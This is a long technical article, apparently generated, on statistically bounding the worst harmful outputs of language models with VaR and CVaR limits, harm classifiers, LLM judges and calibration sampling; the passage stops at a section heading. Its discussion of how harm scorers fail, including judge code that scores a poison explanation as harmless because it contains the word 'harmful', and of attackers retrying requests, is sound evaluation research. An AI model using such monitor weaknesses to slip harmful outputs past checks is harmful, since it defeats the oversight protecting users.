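# Keeping the most harmful outputs of a language model below a set limit: calibrating prompts, decoding settings and filters on tail risk

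## What a guarantee on the worst outputs of a language model says

Tail-risk calibration is a family of statistical procedures for choosing how to run a language model so that its most harmful outputs stay below a set limit. The procedures select a configuration without changing the model itself. A configuration can be a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every user's message), decoding settings such as temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words), or the threshold of a filter that blocks outputs with high harm scores. The operator runs the candidate configurations on a sample of prompts, scores the outputs for harm, and keeps the configurations for which the sample supports the claim, with a known chance of error, that the worst outputs stay below the limit.

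Operators usually write several system prompts, run each on some user queries, and deploy the one whose answers are most helpful or least toxic on average. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues argued in *Prompt Risk Control* (2024) that a prompt with a good average can still give some users very bad answers, because an average carries no information about outliers. In their chatbot experiment, the system prompt with the best helpfulness score exceeded the toxicity limit they had set.

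Even if a harmful output is very unlikely on any one query, a model that answers enough queries will produce such outputs regularly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the operator should expect about one harmful output a day. They also sent the same harmful requests to safety-tuned models thousands of times, and many requests that had looked safe on a single try eventually got a harmful answer.

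### Loss, risk and the two tail measures

A harm score is a number, usually from 0 (harmless) to 1, that measures how harmful one output is. A refusal scores 0. A classifier such as Detoxify, an open-source toxicity model, can assign scores cheaply. Human raters cost more, but their rating counts as correct when it disagrees with the classifier's.

Zollo and colleagues call the score of a single output its *loss*. They use *risk* for a number that summarises the losses over the whole population of prompts and outputs, including those nobody has seen yet. The mean and the median are both risks, but neither is much use for rare harms, because most outputs are fine and both numbers mainly describe those outputs.

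The measures that do look at the bad end start from the quantile function. Write F(x) for the share of outputs whose harm score is at most x. Then Q(p) is the smallest score x for which F(x) ≥ p. Q(0.5) is the median, and Q(0.9) is the smallest score that at least 90% of outputs do not exceed. Two tail measures follow, each with a tail level β:

- Value at risk: VaR at level β = Q(β).
- Conditional value at risk: CVaR at level β = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from β to 1.

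VaR is the score at which the worst 1 − β share of outputs begins, and CVaR is the average score within that share. Both come from finance, where β is commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) applied them to the losses of investment portfolios. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same β, so keeping CVaR below a limit also keeps VaR below it. Keeping VaR below the limit does not guarantee that CVaR is below it too.

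A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose an operator tries two system prompts, A and B, on the same 20 user queries and sorts the toxicity scores from low to high.

- Prompt A: 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.19
- Prompt B: 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.70, 0.90

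Each list adds up to 2.00, so each prompt has a mean of 0.10. At β = 0.90 the VaR is the 18th score, because 18 of 20 is 90%, and the CVaR is the average of the last two.

| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VaR, β = 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| CVaR, β = 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| VaR, β = 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| CVaR, β = 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The mean does not distinguish prompt A from prompt B. VaR at 0.90 ranks prompt B as safer, which is the wrong answer for anybody worried about severe harm, because prompt B's two terrible outputs fall just beyond the 18th score and this VaR leaves them out. Raising β to 0.95 increases the VaR of prompt B from 0.06 to 0.70. CVaR ranks prompt A as safer at both levels. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) criticises quantile limits because they often understate the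 tail by ignoring whatever lies beyond the quantile.

The exact definition of CVaR matters on a short list. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) noted in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (expected shortfall is another name for the tail average) that most definitions agree when losses vary continuously but may differ when the distribution has jumps, as it does for any finite list. For prompt B, the integral above averages exactly the worst 10% of scores and gives 0.80, while averaging every score at or above the VaR would include the 0.06 and give 0.55. When the cut falls in the middle of a score, that score gets partial weight. At β = 0.925 the tail is one and a half scores long, so the CVaR of prompt B is (0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70)/1.5, or about 0.83.

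Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to compute the CVaR without first finding the VaR. For any cut-off c, their formula adds c to 1/(1 − β) times the average amount by which scores exceed c, with scores below c counted as zero excess. The CVaR is the smallest such sum over all c. For prompt B at β = 0.90, c = 0.06 gives an average excess of (0.64 + 0.84)/20 = 0.074 and a sum of 0.06 + 10 × 0.074 = 0.80.

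### From a list of scores to a guarantee

The 20 scores are only a sample from the population, though we have treated them as the whole of it so far. A small sample can make a bad configuration look safe. Suppose prompt B produces a score above 0.5 on one output in ten. The chance that 20 independent queries produce no such output is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%, so about one operator in eight would see no alarming scores and deploy prompt B.

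The guarantee deals with this bad luck. The operator sets aside a *calibration set*: n prompts, the outputs that each candidate configuration gives to them, and the harm scores. From it the operator computes, for each configuration, an upper confidence bound on the risk, a number somewhat above the risk measured in the sample, with a margin that allows for an unlucky draw. A configuration whose bound is at or below the limit α is certified. In symbols, with R for the true risk of a certified configuration:

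P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) explains that the probability in the standard version of the guarantee is over the random draw of the calibration set. Each configuration has a fixed but unknown true risk, while the calibration set varies, and the choice of configuration varies with it. If a hundred operators each collected their own calibration set for the same model and ran the same procedure with δ = 0.05, about 95 or more would avoid certifying a configuration with a risk above α. For the others, the guarantee does not limit how far above α the risk could be.

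In an example from Zollo and colleagues, a company wants to be 95% confident that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's outputs have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The tail measure is VaR with β = 0.925, the limit is α = 0.05, and the allowed failure probability is δ = 0.05.

β and δ are easy to confuse because both turn into percentages in the nineties. β is the share of the output distribution that the limit applies to, while δ is how often the calibration procedure may fail. Collecting more data can make a small δ practical, but it doesn't change the 7.5% of outputs that the company has chosen to leave outside its VaR limit. α and δ are both 0.05 in this example only by coincidence, since α is a toxicity score and δ is a probability. The operator fixes both before looking at the calibration data.

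### The assumption underneath

Papers in this field describe their guarantees as *distribution-free*, meaning that they hold whatever the shape of the distribution of harm scores, even if it has a long tail, two peaks, or a spike at zero from refusals. Rockafellar and Uryasev remarked that most financial calculations of VaR in their day assumed normally distributed market movements. A distribution-free bound doesn't need that assumption. It also doesn't require knowledge of how the language model works, so an operator can calibrate a proprietary model through its public interface. But because the bound has to hold for every shape, it will usually be well above the true risk for the distribution the operator actually faces.

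A "distribution-free" guarantee still requires the calibration prompts and the prompts that arrive after deployment to be independent draws from the same distribution. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, stressed that this requirement does not apply to the model's training data, which may come from anywhere.

For a public chatbot, the weakest point of the guarantee is its assumption that the messages in calibration and deployment are independent draws from the same distribution. Users ask different things in December than in June, and twenty messages from one long conversation are not independent. Attackers look for prompts that work, then send more of them. The system also has to stay the same. Zollo and colleagues assume the same temperature in calibration and deployment, and if a provider updates the model behind an interface,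 the guarantee can lapse without anyone noticing. Calibrating on attack prompts alone doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting bound applies only to a population of such attacks and not to ordinary traffic.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee applies to a population of outputs, and Zollo and colleagues caution that it does not cover any individual user. A group that sends 5% of the prompts could in principle receive all of the worst 5% of outputs while the overall VaR and CVaR stay within their limits. An operator worried about a particular group can calibrate separately on that group's prompts if there is enough data from it.

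The guarantee also doesn't limit how harmful any single output can be. Under the company's limit, a VaR of at most 0.05 with β = 0.925, up to 7.5% of outputs may score above 0.05, and all of those could score 1, the most harmful score. At a million outputs a day, that is 75,000 outputs. A CVaR limit with the same α and β is far stricter, but a system that meets it could still produce up to 0.075 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 3,750 outputs a day that score 1, if every other output scored zero.

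The guarantee gives no useful information about the single worst output. A kind of output that occurs once in 10,000 responses will be missing from a calibration set of 1,000 about nine times in ten, and no calculation on the other scores can recover how bad it is. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) assigns the maximum possible loss to whatever probability it cannot place at or below the highest observed score. The resulting bound on the worst output is therefore just the maximum possible loss.

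The guarantee also doesn't cover usefulness. A model that refuses every request has a harm score of zero on every output and satisfies any limit, so an operator has to weigh helpfulness alongside the guarantee. If no candidate meets the limit, the procedure returns nothing, and the operator has to improve the model or accept a higher α. The bound applies only to the classifier's scores, so it misses any kind of harm that the classifier misses.

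### Where the methods come from

Guarantees that keep two percentages separate date back to at least the 1940s, when statisticians were building tolerance regions, which contain a chosen share of a population with a chosen confidence. Bates and colleagues brought this form of guarantee to modern prediction models in 2021, for the average loss, on the condition that the loss moves in only one direction as the operator raises a single parameter. *Learn then Test*, first circulated later that year, removed the condition by treating each value of the parameter as a hypothesis to test. In 2022 Snell and colleagues extended the guarantees from the average to VaR, CVaR and other measures built from quantiles, and *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo and colleagues), first circulated in 2023, used these methods to choose system prompts. Chen and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to set a filter on a language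 model's outputs, with tighter bounds than before, but their proof gives the stated confidence only in the limit of ever larger calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly instead of through a high-probability bound. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, criticised Snell's bounds as too conservative and Chen's as unproven for finite samples, and proposed a method meant to fix both problems. Most of this work keeps the same-distribution assumption. *Prompt Risk Control* had already relaxed it in part: it also corrects the quantile bounds for a changed mix of prompts, as long as the harm to expect from any given prompt stays the same and the operator has a sample of the new prompts, which need no harm scores. Earlier in 2026, Chen, Shen and colleagues dropped the assumption altogether in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional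 Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*. Their method adjusts the filter after every round and keeps the CVaR of the outputs actually produced close to or below α over a long run, even if an adversary picks the prompts. However, it needs a continuing supply of harm scores during deployment, and the CVaR may exceed the limit early on.

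## Choosing the harm score, the tail measure and the limit

The company in the earlier example had to choose a toxicity scorer, a tail measure (VaR at 0.925) and a limit (0.05). These choices come before the calibration data, and no later calculation will reveal a bad one, so a certificate looks the same whether the scorer is good or poor.

### What the automated scorers measure

Zollo and Chen both used Detoxify, a classifier from the content-moderation company Unitary, in their experiments. Unitary trained it on comments that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw had released for three public competitions, taken from Wikipedia and a commenting service called Civil Comments. According to the model card of *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the Detoxify models, up to ten people rated each comment, and "toxic" meant rude or unreasonable enough that a reader might well leave the discussion. The classifier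 learned to predict those ratings from the text alone and returns a number between 0 and 1.

A single word can decide the score. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's developers report that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 0.997, while the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.0005.

The opposite error, giving a harmful output a low score, matters more for a chatbot. Annotators labelled comments for rudeness, insults and threats, but weren't asked whether acting on a comment could hurt somebody. A polite reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine would therefore probably score low. Zollo and colleagues also ran a system prompt on questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and the median toxicity score was 0.00083. Both refusals and polite answers that complied with the requests would produce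 a score that low.

Perspective API, Jigsaw's classifier, was the standard tool for years but is being shut down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it and collected its documented errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, missed hatred that takes background knowledge to recognise, and gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 where the same insult in English got 0.97. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so the rest of a long answer did not affect the score.

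Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without clear notice. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used prompt set, with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. If Jigsaw retrains the scorer between calibration and deployment, the certificate applies only to the old version, which no longer exists. Detoxify has public weights, so an operator can keep using one version indefinitely. But it was trained on Jigsaw's data and shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the two classifiers on one model's outputs, but this overlap makes the correlation poor evidence that either classifier agrees with human judgments.

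The main alternative is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model with written scoring instructions. The judge in *TriEval* (2026), a Claude Haiku model, receives a response and a short instruction to reply with one number from 0.0 (completely harmless) to 1.0. The operator can write such an instruction to cover any kind of harm, including dangerous advice. The code around the judge can also cause errors. TriEval's code first searches the response for refusal phrases and, if it finds one, assigns a score of 0.05 without running the judge. The phrases include the single words "harmful" and "inappropriate". A response that explains how to make a poison and adds that misuse would be harmful therefore scores 0.05 and would meet the company's limit.

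### How well the scores match human ratings

In the most direct recent comparison, language-model judges came closer to human toxicity ratings, on average, than Detoxify or Perspective did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. They scored the same sentences with Detoxify, Perspective and 120 judge designs, which combined ten recent models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. In a typical design, the judges' average rating differed from the human average by 0.16 points. Detoxify's ratings were 1.03 points too low on average, and Perspective's were 0.82 too low. On a scale from 0 to 1, Detoxify's error is about 0.17, more than three times the company's limit.

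The test provides limited evidence about the tail, because the items were single sentences from a language model and the researchers left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters. Design choices also affected the judges' scores. Asking for a rating from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average, and in the worst case a change of scale alone shifted the average rating by 0.93. Averaging three different models reduced the typical deviation by 35%. The operator has to freeze the judge's model version, instructions and rating scale along with everything else, because they are all part of the harm score.

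Agreement between model judges and people varies widely on whole chatbot responses. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.86 against one human annotator on 185 responses. Two smaller models in *Chain of Risk* (2026) averaged 0.74 against three people on 80 validation items. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports raw agreement of 78% to 87% with two experts on replies to people seeking mental-health counselling, but a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. Raw agreement makes a judge look more reliable than it is whenever most responses belong to one class, as they do in nearly all safety data.

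LLM judges seem least dependable on advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each of six judges gave the same safety verdict after responses were translated into five languages. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's coefficient, which corrects for chance. The coefficient ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on violence and similar overt harms. On financial and other regulated advice, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for five of the judges and was undefined for the sixth, which gave every response the same verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, reasoning that a language model shouldn't be giving it. The other judges mostly disagreed, so whether a chatbot passes could depend on which judge the operator uses. The study has no human labels to show which judges were right, and stronger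 judges may do better.

### A guarantee about the scorer

Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the loss function. The experiments of Chen and colleagues illustrate this. Their method is meant to control human-rated harm, but human ratings are expensive, so they used Detoxify's scores as the "human" ratings and a deliberately biased retraining of Detoxify as the machine scorer. This is a fair test of the statistics, but the tail that the experiments kept under the limit was the tail of Detoxify's scores.

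The share of outputs that people would rate above α is at most the share that the scorer rates above α plus the share that only people would rate above α. If the company certifies a rate of 7.5% using the scorer, and the scorer misses another 2% of outputs that people would rate above α, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%.

Overall agreement doesn't show how large that second term is. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, half of which it had called safe. They disagreed on the other 14, and the paper concludes that the judge under-reports harm. If more than half of the 14 were missed harms, people objected to at least 8 of the 100 responses that the judge had passed. The share would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic, but it must be very low to enforce a limit on rare harms. A later section describes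 how an operator can estimate and correct this error with a modest number of human ratings.

### Counting bad outputs or weighing them

A limit on VaR is really a limit on how many outputs cross a line. Recall that F(x) is the share of outputs scoring at most x, and that the VaR, Q(β), is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ β. If Q(β) ≤ α, then F(α) is at least F(Q(β)), which is at least β. In the other direction, if F(α) ≥ β, then α is one of the scores that qualify, so the smallest of them can't be larger than α. Hence:

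VaR at β is at most α exactly when the exceedance rate above α is at most 1 − β.

The company's limit depends only on whether each score is above 0.05. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs, of which 925 score 0.05 or less, and the highest of those 925 scores is exactly 0.05.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The other 75 outputs | all score 0.10 | 45 score 0.10, 30 score 0.90 |
| Exceedance rate above 0.05 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
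| VaR, β = 0.925 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CVaR, β = 0.925 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Both models meet the VaR limit. CVaR separates them: for model B it is (45 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.90)/75 = 0.42.

This favors CVaR, but CVaR requires more of the scorer. A VaR limit needs only a scorer that puts outputs on the correct side of α. CVaR averages scores, so the differences between them must reflect differences in harm. Suppose model A's 75 outputs had scored 0.50 each. Its CVaR would be 0.50, worse than model B's 0.42. Squaring every score keeps the outputs in the same order, but model A's CVaR becomes 0.25 and model B's about 0.33, so model B is now worse. The scorer's scale must therefore already reflect judgments about harm, such as whether one output at 0.90 is worse than two at 0.50.

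*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) points out that Perspective and Detoxify scores express how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe it is. The scores also bunch together at the top. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives three outputs from one model that all scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a piece of fiction, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument. CVaR computed on such scores mostly reflects how many outputs the classifier is nearly certain about. With a likelihood score, a VaR limit set at a carefully chosen score is easier to defend. CVaR makes more sense when a judge or human raters score severity on a scale with described steps.

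### Choosing β

The rarer the harm, the higher the tail level β has to be. An output that scores 1 and occurs once in 10,000 responses adds at most 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 to the CVaR at β = 0.90, and it hardly moves the VaR. Chen and colleagues tested β at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but at 0.5 the CVaR is the average over the worse half of all outputs, which is barely a tail.

However, limited data favors a lower β, because more outputs then fall in the tail. Zollo and colleagues calibrated on 3,500 prompts, which leaves about 262 outputs beyond the 0.925 quantile. At β = 0.999, three or four outputs would remain.

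### Where the limit comes from

A toxicity score has no natural unit. Chen and colleagues observe that a score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation and acceptable in historical research. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a half-toxic, half-harmless set of comments, a mixture that no real chatbot produces. They add that researchers commonly turned the scores into labels with ad hoc cut-offs such as 0.7.

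To find reasonable limits for their experiments, Chen and colleagues sorted the prompts' scores, removed the worst 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, and computed the CVaR of what was left. With one setting of their response generator, this gave 0.815, 0.580, 0.356, 0.217 and 0.145, and the other settings gave nearly the same values. They then tested limits from 0.15 to 0.35.

This is sensible for comparing methods, since it avoids limits that are trivial or impossible to meet. But it is a circular way to set a safety limit, because a more toxic model gets a more lenient limit. Zhou measured a CVaR at 0.90 of only 0.021 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 prompts from the same collection. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues took the worst of up to 32 responses to each prompt, but a limit of 0.15 would not constrain Qwen. An operator who copies the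 procedure should run it on a separate, earlier sample, since the guarantee requires a limit that doesn't depend on the calibration data.

Zollo and colleagues simply stipulate 0.05. Neither paper connects its limit to anything that happens to a user.

A better-justified limit would start from the outputs themselves. People who know the setting could read outputs from across the score range and find the score above which an output could get somebody hurt. Suppose they settle on 0.9. The operator then has to decide how often such an output is tolerable, given the number of outputs a day, the chance that a user acts on one, and what the same user could easily find elsewhere. If the operator decides to tolerate one in 1,000 outputs, the VaR limit is α = 0.9 at β = 0.999.

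A CVaR limit requires one more step, which is to convert the tolerable rate into α. For any score t above α, a CVaR of at most α means that the share of outputs scoring above t is at most (1 − β) × α/t, because a larger share would push the tail average over the limit even if every other output scored zero. At β = 0.925 and t = 0.9, a limit of 0.05 allows a share of up to 0.42%, or about 4,200 outputs in a million. To lower that to one in 1,000, the operator needs α = 0.012. The weak point is the tolerable rate, which depends on how often a bad answer leads to an injury, something no harm scorer measures.

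### Whose prompts

Each of these rates is the share of responses to some set of prompts, and the sets usually used in research are odd ones. RealToxicityPrompts contains the openings of sentences from web pages, such as "We know we've underachieved, but this ...", for the model to continue. Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 of them, and Zhou drew 30,000 for each model. The set represents how people write on the web, but hardly anybody uses a chatbot to continue sentences like these.

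Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, which Zollo and colleagues used for their chatbot, is closer to real use, but its conversations with an AI assistant reflect what paid crowdworkers thought to ask. Anthropic's red-team set contains 38,961 attempts to draw out harmful answers. These also came from recruited people, in 2022, and a determined attacker today may behave quite differently.

Newer sets cover more kinds of harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took 50 questions on automated decisions and regulated advice from the AIR-Bench 2024 benchmark, along with 39 on violence, crime and similar subjects, and adapted them to other countries by changing names, places and currencies. These sets help show which kinds of harm a model produces. But their compilers choose how many questions each category gets, so the worst 7.5% of responses to a benchmark is a poor guide to the worst 7.5% of responses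 in a day's traffic. Logs of real messages are a better population than any of these sets. An operator without logs can still make an honest claim by naming the set and the scorer, for example that at most 7.5% of replies to crowdworkers' questions score above 0.05 on Detoxify.

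## Collecting calibration data when both prompts and outputs vary

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same message because the model chooses each word partly at random. The harm score of an output therefore depends on both which prompt happens to arrive and which output the model happens to sample for it. In the calibration data, prompts and outputs have to appear in the same proportions as they will in actual use.

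In the simplest design, the operator draws n prompts from the population, runs each one once at the deployment settings, and scores the n outputs. Each score is a draw from the *pooled distribution*, the distribution of harm scores over all prompts and all their possible outputs. The VaR and CVaR limits in the earlier sections apply to this distribution. The scores are independent as long as the prompts are. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, use the same fact for data that come in groups, such as several measurements on each of many patients. If the groups are independent draws from a population, one randomly chosen measurement per group gives independent draws from the pooled distribution, even when the groups differ widely. In calibration, each prompt is a group and its possible outputs are the measurements.

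The deployment settings matter as much as the prompts. Zollo and colleagues allow the temperature to vary, provided that calibration uses the same mix of temperatures as deployment. If users can set the temperature, the operator should draw one at random for each calibration prompt, with probabilities that match how often users choose each temperature.

Safety evaluations often use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the most likely next word, so that a rerun gives the same answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that this misses any probability of harm too small to change that one answer. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 30% of the time at the deployment temperature, greedy decoding will probably produce a harmless one.

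The error can also go the other way. Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1 the average score is 2/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, and the average rises to 3/4. If the scores measured harm, prompts that produce harmful outputs less than half the time would look safe at temperature 0, and the rest would look worse than they are.

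### Two models with the same pooled risk

This example uses two imaginary models, unrelated to the pair in the last section. In model A, 1% of prompts always produce an output with a harm score of 1, and all other prompts always produce an output that scores 0. In model B, every prompt produces an output that scores 1 on 1% of tries and 0 otherwise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs that score 1 | 1% | 1% |
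| Pooled CVaR, β = 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CVaR of per-prompt average harm, β = 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Prompts with at least one harmful output in 100 samples | 1% | about 63% |

For both models, the worst 5% of outputs are the 1% that score 1 and another 4% that score zero, so the pooled CVaR is 0.01/0.05 = 0.20. The models differ when the operator averages harm within each prompt. In model A, the worst 1% of prompts have an average harm of 1, and the CVaR of the averages is again 0.20. In model B, every prompt has an average of 0.01, so the CVaR of the averages is also 0.01. But 100 samples from any one of model B's prompts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including a harmful output.

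Pooled CVaR is the right measure when each message gets one answer and the operator cares about the total amount of severe harm. By this measure, the models are equally bad. After 300 messages, each has about a 95% chance of having produced at least one harmful output.

The CVaR of per-prompt averages suits a different concern, that some people get a bad answer every time they ask. Model A might fail everyone who describes a particular illness in a particular way, and asking again wouldn't help them. Model A may also be easier to fix, because blocking that 1% of prompts would remove all the harm. Model B is far worse on the last row of the table, which matters if users can regenerate an answer or attackers retry a request until it works.

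If a calibration set has only one output per prompt, an operator cannot tell from it whether the system resembles model A or model B. To tell, the operator needs more than one output for at least some of the prompts.

### Why ten outputs are not ten observations

Suppose the operator has only 1,000 prompts and samples 10 outputs for each. Outputs for the same prompt share its topic and wording, so their scores tend to be similar, and the 10,000 scores usually provide less information than 10,000 independent observations would.

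Miller splits the variance of a score into the sum of the variance between the prompts' averages and the average variance among outputs for the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation ρ is the first part divided by the total. It is 1 for model A, where a second output for the same prompt adds no information, and 0 for model B, where a second output adds as much information as an output for a new prompt.

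Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction. With n prompts and m outputs for each, the effective sample size is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 prompts, 10 outputs each and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000/5.5, or about 1,800, so the 10,000 outputs estimate the mean about as precisely as 1,800 independent ones would. More outputs per prompt would hardly help, because the effective size can never exceed n/ρ, which here is 2,000. Using 10,000 different prompts with one output each would have given 10,000 independent observations for the same number of model calls. Generating several outputs per prompt therefore makes sense mainly when prompts are scarce.

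In real data, correlations below 0.5 can still matter. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. The responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent observations, so the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

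Treating outputs from the same prompt as independent can invalidate a tail guarantee. Suppose an operator samples 10 outputs for each of 100 prompts from model A and finds no harmful output among the 1,000. If the outputs were independent, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of outputs are harmful. But the true rate is 1%, and the sample will be clean whenever it includes none of the 1% of prompts that produce harmful outputs, which happens with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. The procedure therefore fails more than a third of the time, though its stated failure probability is 5%. Using the number of prompts as the sample size gives an upper bound of about 3%, which is correct because the true rate lies below it.

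Replacing n with the effective sample size in an exact bound doesn't solve the problem. Kaur explains that the correction is an approximation for variances, while exact binomial bounds require a whole number of independent trials. She suggests instead modeling how the harm rate varies across prompts. That is reasonable for an ordinary evaluation, but it adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which distribution-free methods are supposed to avoid. The operator would also have to estimate ρ for severe harms from the few severe outputs in the sample.

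Rewordings of the same question cause the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as a single cluster. For one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. Messages from one conversation also belong in one cluster, as do an attacker's successive attempts. Kaur counts an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last answer, as one trial.

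An operator can avoid sampling related messages by taking one message from each conversation. But this gives a two-message conversation the same weight as a two-hundred-message one, so the guarantee applies to a randomly chosen message from a randomly chosen conversation. If the limit is meant for all messages, it is better to draw messages at random from a log large enough that two rarely come from the same conversation.

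### Valid ways to use repeated outputs

An operator who already has 10 outputs per prompt can keep one at random, without regard to the scores. This restores n independent draws from the pooled distribution, so every method in the following sections applies.

Subsampling once discards 90% of the data, and the result depends partly on which outputs the operator kept. An operator who draws several subsamples and reports the one that passes has no guarantee. Averaging over many random subsamples weakens the guarantee. For the related problem of predicting the next observation, Dunn and colleagues prove that it at most doubles the allowed error rate, although in practice the actual error stays close to the original target. Using all the observations at once gives a guarantee only as the number of groups grows to infinity.

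Another option is to keep only the highest score for each prompt. The n maxima are independent, so they give a valid bound on the tail of the worst score among m outputs. The bound also holds for single outputs, since one output can't score above the maximum, but it is often very loose. With 10 outputs per prompt, about 9.6% of model B's prompts have a maximum of 1, so the CVaR of the maxima at 0.95 is 1, five times the pooled CVaR. The maximum is more useful when the system itself generates several candidates and chooses among them, as in a later section on filters.

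Published results are hard to interpret when they confuse the share of prompts that lead to a bad response with the share of responses that are bad. Kaur describes a test in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the share of bad responses could be anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%), and the card doesn't give the exact figure.

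For a VaR limit, there is a way to use all the outputs without changing the question. For each prompt, the operator computes the fraction of its m outputs that score above α. If 2 of 10 outputs do, the fraction is 0.2. These fractions have three useful properties:

- They are independent across prompts, because each prompt contributes one number.
- They always lie between 0 and 1.
- Their expected value is exactly the pooled exceedance rate.

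An upper confidence bound on the mean of these fractions is therefore an upper confidence bound on the exceedance rate. If it is at most 1 − β, the VaR at β is at most α, by the equivalence in the last section. The operator doesn't need to know ρ, because the spread of the fractions already reflects it. For model A with any α below 1, every fraction is 0 or 1, as it would be with a single output. For model B, nearly all the fractions are 0 or 0.1, and a bound that accounts for their smaller spread will be tighter.

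The same approach works for CVaR through Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The operator fixes a cut-off c in advance, averages the excess over c for each prompt's outputs, and computes an upper bound on the mean of these averages across prompts. Dividing that bound by 1 − β and adding c gives a valid upper bound on the pooled CVaR, because the true CVaR is the smallest value of the formula over all cut-offs.

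The operator has to compare harm scores with α or c before averaging them. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question before computing a standard error, which is correct for a mean, since the average of the averages is the overall average, but wrong for a pooled tail. If the operator averaged model B's harm scores over many outputs per prompt and then computed the CVaR, the result would be close to 0.01 instead of 0.20.

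### How often safe-looking prompts turn harmful

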